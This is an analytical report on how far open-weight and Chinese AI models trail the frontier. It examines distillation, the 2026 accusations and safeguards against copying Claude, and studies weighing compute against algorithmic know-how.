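| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best US open-weight model | General | 6 months |

Epoch AI's two averages for open-weight models, three months and then four, don't clearly show that the gap has grown. The earlier figure's 90% interval, 1.1 to 5.3 months, includes the later figure, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two. In 2025 it measured how long open models took to reach each score after closed models did. In 2026 it averaged the lag across every day of the period, which includes the time spent waiting for the next open release. Raschka's figures show how waiting increases the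 lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, released the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December, only because 29 more days had passed.

Chinese models lag longer on average than open-weight models, partly because Meta's Llama models were the best open ones for much of 2023 and 2024. The 14-month maximum in Epoch AI's range is the time it took a Chinese model to surpass GPT-4. American developers no longer lead in open models, and Raschka puts their best one about three months behind the best Chinese one.

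A single figure also hides large differences between abilities. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, in tests by the company Arena. But CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it far behind the leading American models at attacking software, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's cyber score is less certain than those of other models because CAISI based it on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

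AISI found that how far Z.ai's GLM-5.2 lagged varied even within cyber skills. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. AISI gives the network attack less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind. But if the difference is real, open models are further behind on long tasks than on short ones. In 2025, AISI found open models six to ten months behind in cyber skills.

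For GLM-5.2's overall abilities, CAISI (2026) found the closest match to be GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

The amount of progress made in a month also varies. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its general index has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. The leading models now gain as much in seven months as they used to in about 13. Chinese models could therefore be far fewer months behind than they were in early 2024 and still trail by a similar margin in capability.

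### Why a short lag is weak evidence that know-how is common

A developer can match a frontier model within a few months for several reasons other than knowing almost as much as the lab that built it.

Training for the tests, whether on purpose or by leaving their questions in the training data, can make a model look closer to the frontier than it is. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't normally see. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind the frontier. CAISI estimated that V4 was eight months behind, using nine benchmarks, including two with held-out questions.

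However, private tests can be unfair to open models. Testers often run these models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and the hosts' software sometimes makes the models perform worse. Some developers of closed models have also had access to questions that were supposed to be private. The difference between private and public results is probably real, but training for the tests may not explain all of it.

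Distillation is another way to catch up, and it can pass on some of a stronger model's abilities without revealing how its developer produced them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The allegation is unconfirmed, and Z.ai didn't respond to Axios' request for comment. If it is true, GLM-5.2's short lag partly reflects what American labs know, and Z.ai might fall further behind without access to their models.

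The true frontier may also be ahead of what the public can see. DeepMind had Gopher in December 2020 but didn't publish a paper about it until December 2021. Anyone who counted only public models would have thought that rivals needed about 18 months to beat GPT-3, when DeepMind had done it in seven. In that case secrecy hid a follower's progress, but it can just as easily hide a leader's. If the leader keeps models private for *h*<sub>L</sub> months before release and the follower does so for *h*<sub>F</sub> months, then

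$$\text{true lag} = \text{public lag} + h_L - h_F$$

For example, suppose open models are released four months after comparable closed ones. If closed labs wait five months before releasing a model and open developers wait one, the true lag is eight months. Epoch AI and Raschka both warn that labs may have stronger models than those they have released.

Even an accurate estimate of the lag applies only to followers who can learn from the leaders' products and papers, as DeepSeek and xAI did. The lag might grow if the leading labs cut off that access.

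Still, the followers show skill of their own, because they work with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI released less than six months earlier, is about 11 times as high. The two models' scores are too close to separate with confidence. If the compute needed for a given result falls sixfold each year, ordinary progress over those months would explain a reduction by a factor of only about 2.3.

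Moonshot's researchers may have found the rest of the compute saving themselves, although copying or training for the tests could also explain some of it. Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative, so the true ratio might be much smaller. But a team that didn't understand how to train models could hardly have come this close with so few chips.

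## Can rivals copy a model's abilities without learning how it was made?

Rivals can copy a stronger model's abilities to some extent through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. If distillation works well, a lab that sells access to its model can't hold rivals back just by keeping its training methods secret.

### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. The student's developer first collects questions or tasks that the student does badly. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, if possible with the reasoning behind them. It then checks the answers, for example by verifying the mathematics or running the code, discards the poor ones, and trains the student to predict the rest token by token.

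AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small project of this kind. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They put together 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

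The word "distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. In the method that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns from all the probabilities the teacher considers, and training reduces this loss:

$$L_{\text{soft}}=-\sum_{v}p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v)$$

Here *p<sub>T</sub>*(*v*) is the probability that the teacher gives to each possible next token *v*, and *p<sub>S</sub>*(*v*) is the student's. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, notes that companies selling access to a model don't reveal enough for this. An outsider sees only the token *y* that the teacher chose, and has to use a simpler loss:

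$$L_{\text{hard}}=-\log p_S(y)$$

Averaged over many answers, the second loss equals the first, so copying from text alone leads towards the same result but needs more data. Both losses are lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so a student that copied perfectly would be exactly as good as its teacher and would make the same kinds of mistakes.

Discarding wrong answers can raise this ceiling somewhat. If the teacher solves a problem with probability *p* and the developer collects *k* answers, the chance that at least one is right is

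$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a teacher model solves a problem 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight independent answers is correct is about 94%. A student model trained only on the correct answers therefore learns from more accurate work than the teacher usually produces. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized model, Sonnet, was once better than its larger model, Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation inside the company. But if the teacher never solves a problem, collecting more of its answers won't help.

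### How much ability gets across

DeepSeek provided some of the best evidence in January 2025 by distilling R1 into smaller models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME (a hard school mathematics competition), MATH (a wider set of competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
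|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of R1's ability, even though R1, with 671 billion parameters in total, is about 20 times as large. The smallest student lost much more, especially on the harder tests. It scored 33.8% on GPQA, not far above the 25% that guessing would give on four-choice questions.

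DeepSeek used 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or roughly 4 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, buying that much text from a closed model would cost about $100,000.

DeepSeek's R1 paper also describes a Qwen model, the same size as the largest student, that was trained with reinforcement learning alone, without R1's answers. It scored 47% on AIME, compared with the student's 72.6%. For a fairly small model, copying R1's answers worked better than reinforcement learning and took much less compute.

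This was close to a best case for copying, because DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning. Google first showed users Gemini's full reasoning but then hid it, as OpenAI does. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* argues that answers without the reasoning are much harder to learn from. Hiding the reasoning may therefore be one of the less disruptive ways to withhold knowledge, since customers still get their answers.

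Distillation also works better for narrow skills than for general ability. Epoch AI estimates that models distilled from R1 needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models would have needed to reach the same GPQA scores, and at least a hundred times less to reach the same MATH scores. Across a broad set of abilities, Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, and it doubts that this is enough to make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. The evidence for the broader figure is thin. Part of it comes from OpenAI's "mini" models, which are distilled from larger ones. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons, but the mini models are often worse at recalling facts.

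### What the copier still has to do

A teacher model's answers show what good work looks like, but not the model's architecture or data mix, or how its developer made practice tasks and scored the attempts. A team that has only copied answers would struggle to build a model better than the teacher, because it hasn't learned how to find further improvements.

A developer copying another model also has to do its own reinforcement learning, because this training uses the model's own attempts, and another model's attempts can't simply replace them. Interconnects notes that generating the attempts takes most of the compute. The developer also needs the software and practice tasks to run this training on a large scale.

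A teacher can still help by writing tasks or scoring the student's attempts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against written criteria. The technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued that distillation now happens during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important. Lambert disagrees, arguing that models are unreliable graders and that using the strongest ones throughout a large training run would cost too much.

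Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a lab enters a new field, such as research-level physics. The lab can collect answers from a frontier model to give its own model a start. Then it has to produce and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning before the model comes close to Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. Since reinforcement learning now contributes more to a model's final performance, Lambert expects distillation to matter less and less. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that distillation gives reasoning models a useful start but is far from the main reason for Chinese labs' progress. Both views are informed opinions, since neither rests on an experiment that trained the same frontier-scale model with and without distillation.

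Using a teacher model well also takes skill. Lambert, who has worked on the OLMo models, reports that training on a teacher's answers sometimes makes the student worse. Open projects have had trouble switching to the strongest available teachers, and a smaller, less obvious model often works better. A team with no training experience couldn't count on getting a good model by buying a few billion tokens.

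### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using Claude to train their own models, in breach of its terms of service. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. The companies mostly sought help with reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic also says that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which suggests that MiniMax valued training on the latest version.

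Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. That is 25 times as much text as DeepSeek needed to distil R1. Interconnects estimates 150–400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The demonstrations for post-training OLMo 3 came to about 20 billion tokens, so this much text could noticeably improve a model. But outsiders don't know how long the exchanges were or how much of the text the companies trained on.

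DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of the three companies' exchanges, which totalled about 16 million. That was less than a fifth of the number of examples it had used to distil R1, and Interconnects argues that the exchanges made almost no difference to DeepSeek's next model. Even 16 million is few compared with the number of attempts in a large reinforcement learning run. The main run for Reflection's Beam generated over 100 million.

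Anthropic said that its rivals' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models." Its counts are evidence of copying, but they don't show how much the copying improved anyone's model. Anthropic also used the accusations to argue for limits on chip exports, which it had long supported. The three companies it accused had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

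The argument became more heated when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios accused the company of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, had just denied rumours that K3 was a distilled copy and credited the company's own architecture. Moonshot says changes to the model's structure made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2.

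Some people with no obvious reason to defend Moonshot also doubted that copying explained K3. 李 reports that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and criticised K3 for other reasons, accepted that distillation couldn't account for its performance. Researchers interviewed for Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) said the accusation lacked evidence. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced K3, although that leaves open how much Moonshot learned from earlier Claude models.

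The two governments also disagree. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as baseless in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) and said that many US companies distil Chinese models.

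Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used answers from a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the first stage of post-training its own model, Inkling. Thinking Machines could do this legally because Moonshot had released K2.5 openly.

### What happened when American labs tightened access

Anthropic announced stronger defences when it made its accusations in February, but the counts it reported later were higher. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, cites Anthropic's figure of more than 28.8 million exchanges by operators linked to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. In September Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

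By November the defences seemed to be having some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Z.ai had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, that month but was running late. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites another source who said that safeguards had slowed Moonshot.

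This is about as close as anyone has come to a real test of withholding a model from rivals. But the result is hard to measure because the US government restricted Chinese companies' access to chips at almost the same time. Since 19 November, anyone supplying advanced US chips to a data centre abroad has needed a licence if the centre provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of compute. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. DeepSeek used nearly three times as many similar chips for V3's final training run.

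The reports attribute different delays to the two measures.

| Delay | Reported cause | Already happening? |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's GLM-5.5 moves from November to the end of 2026 | Partly distillation safeguards | Yes |
| GLM-5.5 moves to early 2027 or later | Chip rule | No, a forecast |
| Moonshot's work slows by an unknown amount | Distillation safeguards | Yes |
| The interval between Moonshot's major models grows from 6 months to 12 or more | Complete loss of overseas compute | No, a forecast |

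The chip rule had applied for only a week when these reports came out, so it probably wasn't the main cause of the delays that had already happened, though suppliers might have started turning Chinese customers away before it took effect. GLM-5.5 may also be late because of its size. It has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.ai's previous releases, and bigger models bring new problems.

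If Z.ai meets its revised date, the safeguards will have delayed it by perhaps a month or two at most. People expect longer delays from the chip rule, especially for Moonshot, which rents its training compute abroad. Cornelißen cites a report that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Z.ai is less exposed because it has started using its own data centre with Chinese chips. All these estimates come from anonymous insiders, and the longest delays assume the companies lose access completely and find no replacement.

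Chinese developers also responded to the blocks by switching to other models for distillation. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* describes demand for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after its release in September. By December, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that many had switched to Gemini. Google has begun banning suspicious accounts and is preparing further measures, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026). Moonshot also started using Meta's models.

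A block by one or two labs therefore achieves little while a third sells a model nearly as good. Even if all the American labs cut off access, Chinese developers could still learn from one another's open-weight models, which reveal the full probabilities and which nobody can withdraw. Older models can also help train new ones. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan described using GPT-4o, then almost two years old, to help train a smaller model to coordinate AI agents.

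Keeping the best models in-house would do more to prevent copying, but Interconnects predicted in February that no leading lab would stop selling general access soon. It also said that fully preventing distillation was almost impossible. The November reports suggest that partial measures can still slow a rival down.

The delay might not last. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicted that permanently ending distillation would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent labs more than big technology companies with their own data. The difficulties at Z.ai and Moonshot, both independent labs, fit this prediction, but it is too early to know whether they are temporary.

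Being cut off could strengthen Chinese developers in the long run. The researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. In late November, with GLM-5.5 still unfinished, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times that size.

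## How much of AI progress comes from knowledge, and how much from computing power?

Withholding knowledge can slow a rival only if the leading labs are ahead because of what they know. If they are ahead mostly because they have more chips, a rival could learn every secret and still be behind. The two most direct pieces of evidence seem to conflict. A statistical study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that compute explains most of the performance of frontier models, while Anthropic reported in December 2026 that better methods had contributed more in recent years.

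### The MIT study

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It examined how each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, depended on its training compute, release date and developer.

They first corrected each score for lucky guesses and converted it to log-odds. If a model gets a fraction *y* of the questions right, its log-odds are ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)), which is 0 at 50%, about 1.4 at 80% and about 2.2 at 90%. This scale allows for the fact that each extra point is harder to gain near the top. They then fitted this equation:

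$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i}=\beta_0+\beta_c\log_{10}c_i+\delta_t+\nu_j+\varepsilon_i$$

- *c<sub>i</sub>* is the training compute of model *i*, which the researchers took to be six times its parameters multiplied by its training tokens. *β<sub>c</sub>* is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute.
- *δ<sub>t</sub>* is the same for every model released in the same period. It stands for shared progress, meaning better methods that reach the whole field. The study has three periods of nine to twelve months.
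- *ν<sub>j</sub>* is the same for every model from the same developer. This is the "secret sauce" of the title, and the study measures it relative to small developers.
- *ε<sub>i</sub>* is whatever remains for the individual model, and *β<sub>0</sub>* is a constant.

The estimate of *β<sub>c</sub>* is 0.79. Any other term can then be expressed as the amount of extra compute that would have had the same effect:

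$$M=10^{\nu_j/\beta_c}$$

For example, by the study's estimate, DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as a small developer. That adds 0.79 × log<sub>10</sub>(2.3), or about 0.29, to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to about 57%. Ten times as much compute would raise the same 50% score to 69%.

The largest developer effects, for Microsoft and Nvidia, are about 60-fold, enough to raise a score from 50% to 80%. Shared progress over the whole period was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Within the same company, after allowing for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. So a company doesn't apply its knowledge equally well to everything it builds, although some of these models were probably designed for purposes that MMLU-Pro doesn't test.

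These effects are large, but compute grew far more. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. The study divides the improvement as follows.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer (OpenAI instead of Meta) | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
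| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

By this calculation, extra compute alone accounts for more than the entire gain. In a related breakdown, compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which is the source of the headline figure of 80–90%. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute, and that secret methods matter more for making small, cheap models.

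### Problems with the compute figures

The whole result depends on knowing how much compute each model used, and some of the figures look wrong.

In the study, training compute rises almost 5,000-fold from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B used about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup>. OpenAI has never published the number, and the study used an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. That estimate is very hard to believe. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve about 40% of that. At that speed, 100,000 H100s, about as many as xAI had at the end of 2024, would have needed more than three years to train GPT-4.5.

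If GPT-4.5 really used a tenth as much compute, compute would still account for most of the improvement, about 2.1 of the 2.5 points instead of 2.9. The correction would also remove more than half of the puzzling −1.3, which implied that GPT-4.5 was unusually inefficient.

Mertens and colleagues knew these estimates were shaky, so they repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect figures. The best remaining model was DeepSeek's V3, and compute still appeared to be the main reason for its lead over Llama 2. However, the study puts V3 at 10<sup>25.8</sup> operations, which is what the formula gives when all 671 billion of its parameters are counted. V3 uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. With only those counted, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for its 14.8 trillion training tokens, about one-eighteenth as many. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations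 for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3.

This changes the conclusion for that pair of models. V3's score of 73.2% is about 1.8 points of log-odds above Llama 2's. Compute explains 1.5 of those points using the study's compute figure, and only about 0.5 using the lower one. This check is rough, because correcting the figure for every model of this kind would also change *β<sub>c</sub>*. But it suggests that DeepSeek's advantage in know-how was much larger than 2.3-fold.

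For small models, the study may instead overstate how far the compute requirement fell. It reports that the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, to 10<sup>21.4</sup> operations for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made that model by shrinking a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining it on 94 billion tokens, and 10<sup>21.4</sup> matches the compute for the retraining alone. Training the larger model on 8 trillion tokens had taken nearly 300 times as much. Anyone who already has the larger model can make this saving, but it doesn't show that Nvidia could have trained Minitron from scratch with so little compute.

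The developer effects have a similar problem because they include everything that sets one company's models apart. Microsoft's small Phi models learned partly from text that OpenAI's models had written, so some of Microsoft's 60-fold advantage comes from distillation. Training aimed at the test would also count as secret sauce. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap between a company's most and least efficient models rose from 41-fold to 186-fold, and Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers had concentrated on mathematics.

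The study provides very little information about the companies whose secrets matter most. It estimates OpenAI's efficiency at about ten times a small developer's, but the 95% interval runs from roughly a fifth to more than 500 times. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are just as imprecise. The data included few models from these companies, and their compute figures were mostly guesses.

The balance between compute and shared progress also changes near the frontier. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times as much compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds, and shared progress was worth about a 50-fold increase in compute, rather than 7.5-fold. The 50-fold figure may be too high, because errors in the compute figures would make compute seem less important than it is. Still, the result is a reason not to treat 80–90% as settled.

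### Anthropic's own figures

When Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December 2026, he also disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, adds that many used far fewer, and that outsiders tend to overestimate the company's training compute. Kaplan says the models needed so little compute because algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in what models can do. He thinks a developer might even stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single run.

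OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a model trained with just under 10<sup>26</sup> used at most five times as much compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, three years of better methods would reduce it by a factor of 216. Together, the two factors would increase effective compute about 1,080-fold, with better methods contributing more than three quarters of the increase on a logarithmic scale.

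However, Kaplan said "most", and the exceptions could be the models that matter most here. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public information, made this point in reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. He thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and he assumes 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Fable 5. That would be 15 times GPT-4's compute, and better methods would still account for about two thirds of the growth. But Nesov halved his estimate for the Opus 4 models after reading Kaplan's figures, which supports the claim that outsiders had guessed too high.

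Anthropic seems to have expected more growth in training compute. In 2025 it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be "much bigger". Willison quotes the exchange on his blog. More than a year later, most new Claude models were still below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

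Anthropic had a political reason to publicise the figure. Laws in California and New York use 10<sup>26</sup> operations to decide which models face the strictest rules, and Anthropic had been calling since June for a limit of 10<sup>25</sup>. It would have struggled to make that case without showing that frontier models can fall below the existing limit.

Some of the best evidence for Kaplan's view comes from models with nearly the same pretraining loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 also had almost identical losses but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much better loss than o3, a later reasoning model, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. Radar Digital's *Anthropic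 compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the tests used different settings for different models, so small differences between the companies may not mean much.

GPT-4.5 represents the frontier in the MIT study. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they couldn't count the compute these models use while answering. When they included the ten models, frontier progress depended less on compute, although compute remained the largest factor. Epoch AI also found that progress has been faster since April 2024, which is roughly when reasoning models appeared. So the study's data end just as reasoning models were starting to change how much progress depends on compute.

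Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since labs also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This explains much of the apparent conflict with the MIT study, which counts only the compute used to train each model. A lab might use ten times as much compute on failed experiments as on the model that benefits from them, and the study would count the resulting improvement as better know-how.

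### How fast methods improve

Researchers have measured the pace of software progress (better methods rather than more chips) in several ways, and their answers differ widely.

The sixfold yearly figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who published *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* in December 2025. Their difficulty was that tests become too easy within a few years, so researchers rarely give the same test to old and new models. They solved this by assuming that the score of model *m* on test *b* depends on the model's capability *C* and the test's difficulty *D*:

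$$\text{score}_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here *a<sub>b</sub>* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. As long as the tests have some models in common, the equation puts all the models on one scale. The researchers could then ask how much less compute a newer model needed to reach a given value of *C*.

In the MIT study, shared progress produced a 7.5-fold gain over about 20 months, or about 3.5-fold a year. This rate excludes improvements that only one company had. It is also rough, because the whole gain had appeared by the study's middle period, with none afterwards.

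The cost of matching an old result falls even faster. In the online discussion *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one participant reads the data as showing that the cost of reaching an existing test score falls 16- to 26-fold a year, and thinks even that overstates the improvement in methods. Unlike the first developer, later ones can distil stronger models and know which tests they need to pass.

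| Measure | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Language models from 2012 to 2023, the estimate cited by RAND's team | 2.8-fold |
| Shared progress in the MIT study | about 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | about 6-fold |
| Matching an existing test score | 16- to 26-fold |

The lower figures are better for estimating how long secrecy could delay the frontier, because the last figure mostly measures how quickly others can catch up.

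### A few methods account for most of the gain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where gains in AI training efficiency came from. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

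Most of the missing progress turned out to come from methods that help more as compute increases. The most important was the Transformer, which replaced an older architecture called the LSTM that reads text one token at a time. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the team's results. With 10<sup>15</sup> operations, the Transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM, and with 10<sup>17</sup> it was 28 times as efficient. Extrapolating to the compute that Google used in 2017 gives a factor of 91. These figures roughly fit a simple rule:

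$$G(C)\approx 6\left(\frac{C}{10^{15}}\right)^{1/3}$$

*G* is the efficiency gain and *C* is the compute, so increasing compute a thousandfold makes the Transformer's advantage about ten times as large. The other big contribution came from the Chinchilla scaling laws, whose benefit also grows with scale. With these two changes included, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a nearly 7,000-fold gain.

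If a handful of insights produce most of the progress, withholding one of them could slow development far more than withholding hundreds of small improvements. Google and DeepMind published both of these insights, and nobody knows how much later others would have found the Transformer. But an insight that yields large gains only at scale is of little use to a rival with few chips, who might not notice it. A team that compared the two architectures on tiny models would see a useful improvement but have little reason to suspect how valuable it would become in larger ones.

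It also makes knowledge and compute difficult to separate. Suppose a method discovered in 2020 saved 10% of compute at the time and saves 75% on today's larger models. Most of its present value depends on the growth in compute, but all of it is attributed to the method in an efficiency estimate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the distortion is small if labs measure their progress every few months. In his invented example, a lab uses three times as much compute in 2026 as in 2025, and its new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones. With 2025's compute, they would still be 2.5 times as efficient, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the extra compute.

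Official compute figures can also hide the contribution of knowledge. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard to keep their chips busy as clusters grow. If a lab uses 40% of its chips' full speed one year and 40% of a much larger cluster's the next, an outsider sees more compute but no improvement in methods. A team without those engineers might get far less from the same chips.

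Some people doubt that the smaller improvements are as minor as Gundlach's experiments suggest. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares published families of models and finds a more than tenfold gain in efficiency on one test of common sense, without distillation or synthetic data. It attributes about a twofold gain to Muon alone, a newer rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. These gains all come from methods that are already published, so new secrecy couldn't take them away from anyone.

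### Can know-how make up for having fewer chips?

Epoch AI examined whether developers with a tenth of the frontier labs' compute could keep up through better know-how. Several Chinese companies face a compute gap of that size. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Epoch AI argues that know-how closes the gap between a richer and a poorer developer only if it helps the poorer one more. If one lab has ten times the effective compute of another and both double their efficiency, the difference is still tenfold. To catch up, the poorer lab has to invent faster, copy more from the richer lab than the richer lab copies from it, or learn from the richer lab's models.

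Labs with less compute seem unlikely to invent faster than labs with more. A shortage of chips does push researchers to look for savings, and a smaller lab can take risks that would be too expensive in a huge training run. But labs with more compute can run more experiments, and they gain more from methods that improve with scale. OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, produced the Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models.

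Copying helps followers, but it takes time. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving their models in the meantime. Large labs also read what smaller ones publish and can copy it. Two followers, MiniMax and Zhipu, still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that copying doesn't make most research unnecessary.

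Distillation clearly helps developers who are behind, but Epoch AI doubts that it saves them enough compute to catch up. Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete fully at the frontier, though it says that the evidence is limited and that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change this.

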